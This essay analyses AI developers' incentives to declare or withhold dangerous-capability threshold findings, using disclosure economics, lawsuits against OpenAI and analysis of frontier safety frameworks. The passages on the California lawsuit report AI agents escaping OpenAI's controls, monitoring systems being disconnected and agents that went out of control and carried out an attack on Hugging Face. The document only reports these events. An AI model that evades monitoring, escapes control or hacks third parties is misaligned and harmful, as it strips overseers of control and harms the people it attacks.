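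California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face does not follow this pattern, at least in its opening argument. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opens by using OpenAI's general warnings against it, without quoting any threshold finding. He points out that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing "models it knew to be dangerous". A threshold declaration would support this argument well, since it is a dated admission of what the developer knew, so a developer that makes one does risk creating evidence against itself.

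Staying silent would not remove that risk. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general argued that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". They cited notes in which an AI agent had explained how to escape OpenAI's controls, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. These internal events became public without OpenAI choosing to publish them. Investigators can look for such evidence at a company that has never declared anything.

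Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public while its controls were failing. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards.

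The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each undisclosed incident, the penalty would be around $270,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts may count violations differently, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change how it operates. For a large developer, such orders and the damage to its reputation would matter far more than the fine.

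### Praise, trust and readiness for regulation

Specialists praised OpenAI's first biological declaration. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, Teran recommended that other developers follow OpenAI's decision to rate the model High without definitive evidence. Teran still wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access. Such praise probably helps with recruiting and access to policymakers, but few businesses rely on biosecurity experts' advice when choosing a chatbot.

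Trust among business customers would be worth more. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called safety "central to" Anthropic's brand and warned that a failure could damage the trust of large companies. This suggests that a developer can lose trust through a failure, but it doesn't show that declaring a threshold earns any. A buyer might reasonably see a declaration as evidence of careful testing, or as a reason to keep the model away from sensitive work.

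Anthropic's first declaration did not drive business customers away in large numbers. A year later, in June 2026, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that its net revenue retention was about 140%. That means a typical group of existing customers, including those that left, spent about 40% more than the year before. The declaration could still have driven away some biology customers without noticeably changing the total.

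Developers that already test, document and publish their findings also have less to change when a law requires it. OpenAI lobbied against California's AI safety law in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to make the law stricter. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and that the request could improve the company's standing with regulators and investors after the Hugging Face attack. If the expert is right, part of the benefit of declaring thresholds comes only when the law forces rivals that have not declared them to catch up.

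### What the sales figures can show

Anthropic's business grew quickly after its declaration about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A year later, Anthropic stated a run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* by AllMind, a company that builds on Anthropic's models. Martin Cid Magazine reported quarterly revenue of $4.8 billion at the start of 2026 and an expected $10.9 billion in the next quarter. Mowshowitz found in the share filing that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

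These figures make it unlikely that declaring was ruinous for Anthropic, but the company might have grown faster without it. The same improvement in a model can bring it to a threshold and make it more useful to customers, so the models that developers declare are often the ones that would sell best anyway. Martin Cid Magazine credits much of Anthropic's growth to its programming tools, and programmers rarely ask about pathogens, so restrictions on that subject would seldom affect them.

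OpenAI and Google made similar declarations within three months of Anthropic's, so customers who wanted to avoid a declared model would have had to give up all three companies' leading products. Anthropic's growth is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a developer that declares when its closest rivals don't.

Slower growth is just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the government's order and the launch of Fable 5 with its strict biology filters. Either might have contributed, but no company can keep doubling its revenue every quarter.

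Comparing companies' valuations doesn't help much either. Forkast put OpenAI at about $852 billion, close to Anthropic's valuation, but both had made declarations, and investors were pricing many other things. A useful test would compare what biology and security customers spent before and after a developer changed its safeguards, and before and after a declaration that came without new safeguards. It would also need matching figures from a developer that has made no declaration, such as xAI. The developers hold these figures and have commercial reasons to keep them private.

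### When declaring pays

A simple calculation shows how these costs and gains fit together. Suppose a developer believes that its model may have reached a threshold and is deciding whether to say so. It measures everything in the same units, such as percentages of annual revenue:

- b is the value of the trust it gains by declaring.
- s is the cost of the safeguards it must add if it declares.
- d is the value of the sales it loses to rivals that have not declared.
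- p is the probability that someone exposes its silence.
- L is its loss if that happens.

Declaring is worth b − s − d. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone exposes it, so on average silence is worth −pL. Declaring is the better choice when b − s − d is greater than −pL, which is the same as:

pL > s + d − b

Suppose b = 2, s = 5, d = 3 and L = 20. These values, like the variations below, are illustrative. The right-hand side is 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, so p must exceed 6/20, or 0.30. A developer that thought it had a one-in-five chance of exposure would stay silent. If its rivals also declare, d falls to 0, the right-hand side falls to 3, and p need only exceed 0.15. The same developer would now declare, although its model has not changed.

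| Situation | s | d | b | L | Declaring pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals stay silent | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Rivals also declare | 5 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Rivals stay silent; legal exposure from declaring cancels half the trust gained | 5 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Rivals stay silent; developer would add the same safeguards anyway | 0 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Same, but exposure is less damaging because the safeguards exist | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.20 |

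The last two rows are closest to xAI's position in 2025. A developer that has already paid for safeguards saves nothing on them by staying silent, so s drops out and a small chance of exposure should be enough to make it declare. d should also be smaller, since customers who leave over refusals would leave with or without a declaration. But the developer also has less to fear from exposure, because it can reply that it protected the public all along. It might still stay silent if it worried more about headlines and lawsuits than about exposure, or if it believed that its model was below the threshold.

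The evidence is better for some terms than for others, and nobody has measured b or d. The computing part of s was substantial in early 2025 and is now small. The refusal costs are real but fall mainly on biology and security, so they matter more to a developer that hopes to sell to laboratories than to one that sells coding tools. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 suggest that L can be large for a developer accused of concealment, but those troubles followed a cyberattack. A developer exposed for not declaring a threshold, without an accident to draw attention to it, would probably lose much less.

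Disclosure laws can raise p and L, and shared tests or legal protection could change the other terms. But L covers only what the developer would lose. If a silent developer's model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who were never its customers. Silence can therefore be profitable for a developer even when a declaration would be better for everyone else.

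## What others conclude when a developer says nothing

The complaint against developers that make no declaration depends on readers taking silence to mean that a model is below the threshold. If they do, a developer that makes a declaration looks more dangerous than one that says nothing, whatever their models can do. But economists have studied what firms disclose for more than forty years, and their best-known result is that buyers, under ideal conditions, treat silence as the worst possible news. Almost every firm therefore discloses under those conditions.

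### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers will pay only for the smallest number that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best to give the true number.

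Economists call this process unraveling, because silence becomes less attractive to one group after another. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and who can each show an employer a transcript.

1. At first only students above 3.8 show their transcripts. The others average 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.9 of anyone who stays silent.
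2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by showing theirs. The remaining silent students average 2.45.
3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 do the same, and the average of the silent group falls to about 2.2.
4. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reveals everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledged that this relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader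 of a model card that reports only a few selected benchmarks would be wise to assume the same about the unreported ones.

For dangerous capabilities, the reassuring result is that a model is below the threshold. If unraveling worked here, every developer that could prove this would publish the proof, and readers would assume that a silent developer's model was above the threshold.

### How cost and ignorance protect silence

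In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. A firm then discloses only if its news is better than what the audience assumes about silent firms by more than the cost. Smith gives the condition for the cut-off T, above which firms disclose:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here c is the cost of disclosing, x is the firm's quality, and the right-hand side is the average quality of all firms below the cut-off. For the students, that average is (2 + T)/2, so the cut-off is T = 2 + 2c. If showing a transcript is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 stay silent. If it is as bad as losing a full point or more, nobody discloses.

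Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's answers is that the audience may not know whether the manager has any news. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among the uninformed. Applying the formulas from Smith's slides to the students gives these results:

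| Conditions | Informed students who stay silent | What an employer assumes of a silent student |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and all students know their grades | None above 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Disclosure costs 0.3 points | Those below 2.6 | 2.3 |
| One student in ten does not know their grade | Those below 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Half of the students do not know their grades | Those below 2.83 | 2.83 |

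Even a little doubt about who is informed helps the weakest students a lot. When one student in ten is uninformed, about a quarter of the informed ones can stay silent, and the employer assumes that a silent student with a 2.1 has a 2.48. Cost and ignorance both make silence less damaging, but in every row the employer still assumes that a silent student has less than 3.0, the average of all students.

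Readers treat silence as good news only if they expect firms to disclose bad news. Smith notes that managers often do, perhaps to build a reputation for frankness or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. Safety frameworks create a similar expectation, because if a developer has promised to report when a model reaches a threshold, its silence suggests that the model has not. Readers can therefore reasonably take silence to mean "threshold not met" if the developer has made such a promise, tested the model and kept its word.

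### Why threshold findings do not unravel

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a seller can prove, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can check because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim that its model is below a biological threshold is closer to the doctor's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, with overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which the paper attributes to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that nobody can measure.

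These marks are harsh, based on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54%. Because the definitions are so loose, a developer whose model is safe has trouble proving it, so readers cannot conclude much when a developer offers no proof.

Proving that a model is safe is also expensive, because the most convincing evidence would come from a laboratory study with novices. A developer with a fairly safe model may decide that reassuring others is not worth the money, and publish nothing.

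A warning may also hurt the developer that issues it if competitors learn from it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only once it has evidence that others can verify. The warning also gives a rival some indication of how far the laboratory's research has progressed, and the rival may make its next investment sooner as a result. This response hurts advanced laboratories most, so in the model they withhold warnings more often than others do. If Ding is right, readers should be least reassured by silence from the developers most likely to have a dangerous model.

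Ding's argument applies better to unreleased models than to the declarations of 2025. Once a model is on sale, rivals can measure its ability for themselves, and they learn little more from a statement about biology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all declared, were also among the leading developers. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra is closer to the situation Ding describes, because OpenAI had not yet released the model. The fear of helping rivals did not stop that announcement, though it may have prevented others in cases that never became public.

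### The reward for not testing

Dye's problem is more serious for AI than for company accounts. A firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings, but a developer may not know whether its model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer may also choose not to find out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Consumers cannot distinguish a firm that never looked from one that looked and hid the answer, so both sell at the same price.

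Polinsky and Shavell found that firms have more reason to test when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm earns 10 if it says nothing, 15 if it publishes good results and 6 if it publishes bad ones, and that good and bad results are equally likely. If the firm may withhold bad results, testing brings in an average of (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, which is 2.5 more than not testing. If it must publish whatever it finds, the average is (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5, a gain of only 0.5. A test that costs 1 is therefore worth running only if the firm may withhold bad results.

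Developers that have promised to publish are therefore the most tempted not to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all made such promises, and none of them has to commission a laboratory study with novices. There is no evidence that they avoided these studies for fear of the results, and the time and expense are enough to explain the lack of them. But a developer that runs a study and gets a bad result has to declare that its model has reached the threshold, whereas without the study it can keep saying that it lacks definitive evidence.

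A developer without such a promise risks less by testing its model privately. It can learn what the model can do, use the results to design filters, and publish only the favorable ones. The remaining deterrent to testing is that internal results may later become evidence in court. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter policing of selective reporting has a similar drawback, because firms hide less information but also search for less.

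### News that is both good and bad

The apple example is simple because every buyer wants more apples. Investors and customers learn from a threshold declaration that a model is unusually capable, while regulators and the public learn that it may be unusually dangerous. *Silence is Safest* (2018) deals with firms that are uncertain what their audience prefers. A firm that does not know whether a fact will please or alarm its audience has no clearly favourable news to reveal, so unraveling may never start.

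AI developers can partly avoid this difficulty by advertising a model's ability separately from its dangers. They can publish scores in coding, mathematics and science without mentioning weapons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It attributes this to incentives, since capability results help to sell a model while risk results could increase legal liability. Only four of the thirteen companies it assessed (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Customers who have already seen the benchmarks get little more good news from a declaration, and mostly learn about the risks. A declaration is still good news for customers who want the dangerous ability for legitimate reasons, such as a security firm or a virology laboratory.

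### What silence tells a careful reader

The meaning of silence depends on who is silent, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose that 60 of 100 models from different developers are over a threshold. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these models should put the chance that it is over at 60%. Suppose also that developers that test declare 90% of the time when the model is over the threshold and 20% of the time when it is not, because some declarations are precautionary. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

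If all the developers test, they declare 54 of the 60 dangerous models and 8 of the 40 safe ones, which leaves 6 dangerous models and 32 safe ones undeclared. Silence from a developer known to test is therefore good evidence that its model is safe, since the chance that an undeclared model is over the threshold is 6/38, or about 16%.

Now suppose that only half of the developers test, and the reader cannot tell which. The testers leave 3 dangerous and 16 safe models undeclared. The others declare nothing, which adds 30 dangerous and 20 safe models. The chance that an undeclared model is dangerous is now 33/69, or about 48%.

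| Silent developer | Stays silent if over the threshold | Stays silent if not | Chance that the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to test and usually declare | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Even chance of having tested | 55% | 90% | 48% |
| Known not to have tested | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Known to test but to hide nearly every bad result | 90% | 100% | 57% |

A reader who treats every silence like the one in the first row will badly underestimate the risk from the other three kinds of developer. A developer with no capability threshold belongs with the non-testers here even if it tests thoroughly, because it would never declare that a model had reached one, whatever it found. xAI was in this position in 2025, as were the main Chinese developers. A reader could still learn from their test scores, but not from the missing declaration.

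The 16% is too low for some known testers, because it combines models that testers report are below the threshold with models about which they publish no conclusion. Google did the former for Gemini 3 Pro, and gave its reasons. Suppose testers publish such findings for 28 of the 32 safe models they leave undeclared, and never for a dangerous one. That leaves 6 dangerous models and 4 safe ones with no published conclusion, so the chance that such a model is dangerous is back to 60%. Once other developers routinely explain why their models are below a threshold, failing to do so starts to look suspicious, much as Grossman and Milgrom would expect.

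One company's declaration is also some evidence about its competitors' models, so it should change the starting figure for them. If OpenAI declares that its model has reached a threshold, and a silent rival's model scores about the same, a reader has grounds to raise the estimate for the rival, say from 60% to 75%. If there was an even chance that the rival had tested its model, its silence would then lower the estimate only to about 65%.

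### How real audiences have responded

Laboratory experiments suggest that ordinary readers judge silent developers too favourably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. People who read about AI models almost never find out whether a silent developer's model was over a threshold, so they have little chance to learn from the same mistake.

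Specialists reacted differently when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan treated the missing report as a failing and did not suggest that it meant the model was safe. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but his inference is sound. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His reply ruled out the innocent explanation that xAI had nothing to report, so under Milgrom's theory it should have made readers more suspicious.

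OpenAI's declaration about ChatGPT agent came the same week and drew alarming headlines, such as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). Coverage of xAI was about missing paperwork. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that OpenAI had the more dangerous model, without consciously concluding anything about Grok.

This supports a weaker version of the claim about silence. Journalists who noticed that xAI had published nothing did not report that Grok 4 was below a threshold. But most people probably don't notice when a declaration is missing, and a developer benefits about as much when people never ask whether its model has crossed a threshold as when they wrongly assume it hasn't.

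Developers that say nothing get lower safety ratings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives no credit for results a company has not published, and Stelling and colleagues give low marks for commitments that a framework omits. This gives developers some incentive to disclose more, but the ratings measure openness and the quality of written policies. A low score shows that a company has told outsiders little, and readers still have to look elsewhere to learn what its model can do.

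Governments with their own testers don't have to infer a model's capabilities from its developer's silence. The American and British institutes tested Chinese models whose developers had declared no threshold, which suggests that officials did not treat the lack of a declaration as evidence enough of whether the models were dangerous. Those tests barely covered biology, so officials may still depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them about it.

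Evidence about customers is scarce. The Transparency Index observes that investors, the media and the public use published test results to decide which models are most useful. A company choosing a coding tool has little reason to ask whether the model could help a novice grow a virus. A purchasing rule that required suppliers to state whether a model had reached a threshold would stop them from benefiting when customers don't ask.

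### Whether declarations are marketing

Some critics draw the reverse inference, that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful or to bring about rules that hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulators. Sacks was attacking the company's warnings in general, but the same suspicion extends to threshold declarations. It has some economic support. In Ding's model, a warning signals progress, which a laboratory would rather hide from rivals but may be glad to show investors. Developers have also sold restricted access to the models they warned about.

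The details of the declarations do not fit well with the explanation that companies make them to impress buyers. Google gave its finding about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think little prominence and soon withdrew it, and OpenAI published some unimpressive test results for ChatGPT agent. A company that only wanted to impress buyers could have done what xAI did, which was to report that Grok 4 far exceeded human experts in biology without accepting any of the obligations that follow from a declaration. Even if a company had a commercial motive, its finding could still be true, and the published evidence is a better way to judge that than the company's reasons for publishing it.

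Readers should learn something from a declaration even if they suspect the developer wants publicity. With the rates used above, 54 of 62 declared models, or 87%, are over the threshold. Suppose developers like the publicity so much that they also declare 60% of their safe models. There would then be 54 dangerous and 24 safe models among those declared, and the chance that a declared model was over the threshold would fall to 69%, still above the 60% the reader started with. Silence from a known tester would also become less reassuring. With fewer safe models left undeclared, the chance that an undeclared model was over the threshold would rise from 16% to 27%.

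## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

A developer that releases a dangerous model without declaring that it meets a threshold may also change what its rivals have to do. Suppose company A finds that its model meets a biological threshold and adds expensive filters. Company B then releases an equally capable model with weak filters and makes no declaration. People who want help with a weapon can now use B's model, so A's filters prevent less harm than before. A can then argue that loosening its filters would add little danger.

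This is a marginal-risk argument. It affects how much A must do about its finding but not the finding itself, because the thresholds compare a model with older tools, not with B's product. If A's safety framework has a competitor clause, that clause can allow A to do less on the basis of this argument, even if B has never mentioned a threshold.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI published its clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to:

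1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) was already reporting criticism of the clause the next day.

The first two conditions are fairly hard to meet. To confirm that a silent rival's model is high-risk, OpenAI would probably have to test it. With an open-weight model, OpenAI could do this by downloading the model and training away its refusals. With a closed model such as Grok, it would have to get past the rival's filters or rely on the rival's published scores. And by acknowledging the adjustment, OpenAI would in effect announce that someone had released a dangerous model without proper protection.

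The last two conditions get easier to meet as rivals get more careless. The third concerns the increase in overall risk, which shrinks as the models already available become more dangerous. The fourth sets OpenAI's minimum safeguards relative to the rival's. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any filter on a closed model would count as more protective.

The clause was probably still in force in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework by then and may drop or change the clause.

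OpenAI does not appear to have used it. Under the second condition, any proper use would leave a public record, and none is known. In 2026 the company was adding safeguards rather than removing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start, according to GovAI's history of it. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also invest in making the case for regulation to the US government. All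 this was in a footnote, and many readers took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. It argued that the outcome depends on what all developers do and that no single developer can secure it. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. That sentence was still in the policy in July.

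GovAI reports a second reason. Under the old rule, finding that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that finding.

There is some evidence of that pressure. The old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The new policy then removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a harder threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A critic can say that Anthropic changed the standard just as its models were about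 to meet it. One would also expect this change if the incentive problem was real and Anthropic wanted to be rid of it.

Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can give the same result when everyone knows what rivals are doing, but when nobody knows, the new rule leaves safeguards weaker than the old one did.

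The obligations Anthropic gave up were mostly future ones, and it did not weaken any protection it already had. One was to reach a level of security meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now recommends that level to the whole industry instead.

Critics saw a broken pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's reviewers were also negative at first, but came round. They thought Anthropic had three options:

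- It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. That would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow. They were also less troubled than others because the promise had always been conditional and they had never thought a pause was likely.

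The argument that the pledge was conditional is a weaker defence than it seems. Anthropic withdrew the pledge instead of invoking the escape clause, since by its own account the condition had not occurred. Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic abandoned a pledge, but GovAI may still be right that abandoning it publicly was better than leaving it formally in place.

GovAI also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. It was also concerned that Anthropic wasn't campaigning hard enough for regulation, given its own argument that the problem is one of collective action.

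### What Anthropic must publish and who must approve it

In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July, as current. That version defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's models are lower in light of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a rival's model is not obviously unavoidable if the rival could still withdraw the model or repair its filters.

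Two sets of rules limit the argument. The first applies if Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. Its risk report must then also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

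The second applies if the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve it too. Anthropic decides for itself whether the role was major, and if the argument counts only "partly", the report does not need the extra approvals.

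Even with these approvals, Anthropic must still acknowledge significant absolute risk, as it promised, and must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. In the worst case, Anthropic could report that its model is dangerous and that it is going ahead because other companies' models are dangerous too. GovAI doubts that such a report would provoke the public and regulators as much as a broken promise to pause would.

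### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The first two situations depend on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only a biological threshold does not qualify.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
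|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model, or soon will be | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
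| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and a similar or lower cost for Anthropic | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply in that case, because it would have no clear lead and could not show that everyone else was safe. This is consistent with its collective-action argument, but it is also the situation in which the public would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

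A competitor that keeps its results private can release Anthropic from the first two promises without doing anything dangerous. The first scenario requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which is hard to get about such a company. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one company that publishes nothing may be enough to rule it out. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

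The first two scenarios may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a share filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

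Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model, as the appendix defines it. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expects them. It wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Marginal reasoning at xAI, Meta and Google

xAI used a marginal argument in its April 2026 report on Grok 4.20. It wrote that the model does not exceed the frontier in cyber capability and so does not substantially raise risk. The premise is plausible, since Grok 4.20 did worse than Meta's Muse Spark on a standard set of hacking challenges.

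The conclusion assumes that attackers can already use the better models for the same purposes, but often they can't. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted customers or guard them with filters. A weaker model with poor safeguards can give an attacker more help than a stronger one the attacker can't use. xAI should therefore have compared Grok with the help attackers can already get, rather than with what the best models can do.

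Meta's 2025 framework focused on "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that attackers could not already achieve with existing tools. It reserved its critical rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome. If existing tools include rivals' models, an outcome stops being net new once any company releases a model that makes it possible. Two equally capable models would raise a similar problem, because neither would uniquely enable the outcome. Meta's newer framework avoids this dependence on rivals' models for its high-risk rating by comparing a model only with tools that lack general-purpose AI.

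Google DeepMind treats its safeguards partly as recommendations to the whole industry. It reasons that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt something similar, and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires a dangerous release first, because Google could cite a general lack of progress on safeguards elsewhere.

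### How risk can rise in small steps

The main objection to marginal reasoning is that each release makes the next one look less harmful by comparison, so total risk keeps rising even though no single developer adds much.

Let a be the risk a new model would pose if it were the only model available, with its safeguards on, and let R be the risk from models already released. Suppose attackers always use the most helpful model they can get. The new model's marginal risk is then a − R if a is larger than R, and zero otherwise. The sequence below is invented. Its figures are the percentage chance of a catastrophic attack in a year, and every developer follows a rule against adding more than half a percentage point.

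| Release | Risk from earlier models (R) | Absolute risk of the new model (a) | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The risk reaches 3% even though every developer follows the rule. If the sixth developer had released first, its model would have added three percentage points of risk and broken the rule. The seventh model is just as dangerous as the sixth, but its developer can correctly report that it adds no risk. If every developer had kept to an absolute limit of 1%, the releases would have stopped after the second.

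The table understates the risk that the seventh developer adds, because an extra model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards of any given model, and success with one model is independent of success with another, then having seven models available raises the attacker's chance to 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The seventh model adds only about five percentage points, half as much as the first, and again no developer is responsible for more than a small part of the total. In practice, a method that defeats one model often works on others, so the chances are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

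R may also fall if a company repairs the filters on a closed model. But a dangerous open-weight release raises R more or less permanently, because nobody can recall the copies.

So far, the ratchet has had little visible effect on the safeguards companies use against biological weapons. No leading developer is known to have weakened its filters and cited a rival's release as the reason. The effect is clearer in promises about the future, such as Anthropic's former commitment on security against governments.

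Thresholds with fixed baselines also help, because the baselines do not change when a rival releases a model. Anthropic, for example, suggests judging whether a model meets its novel weapons threshold by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

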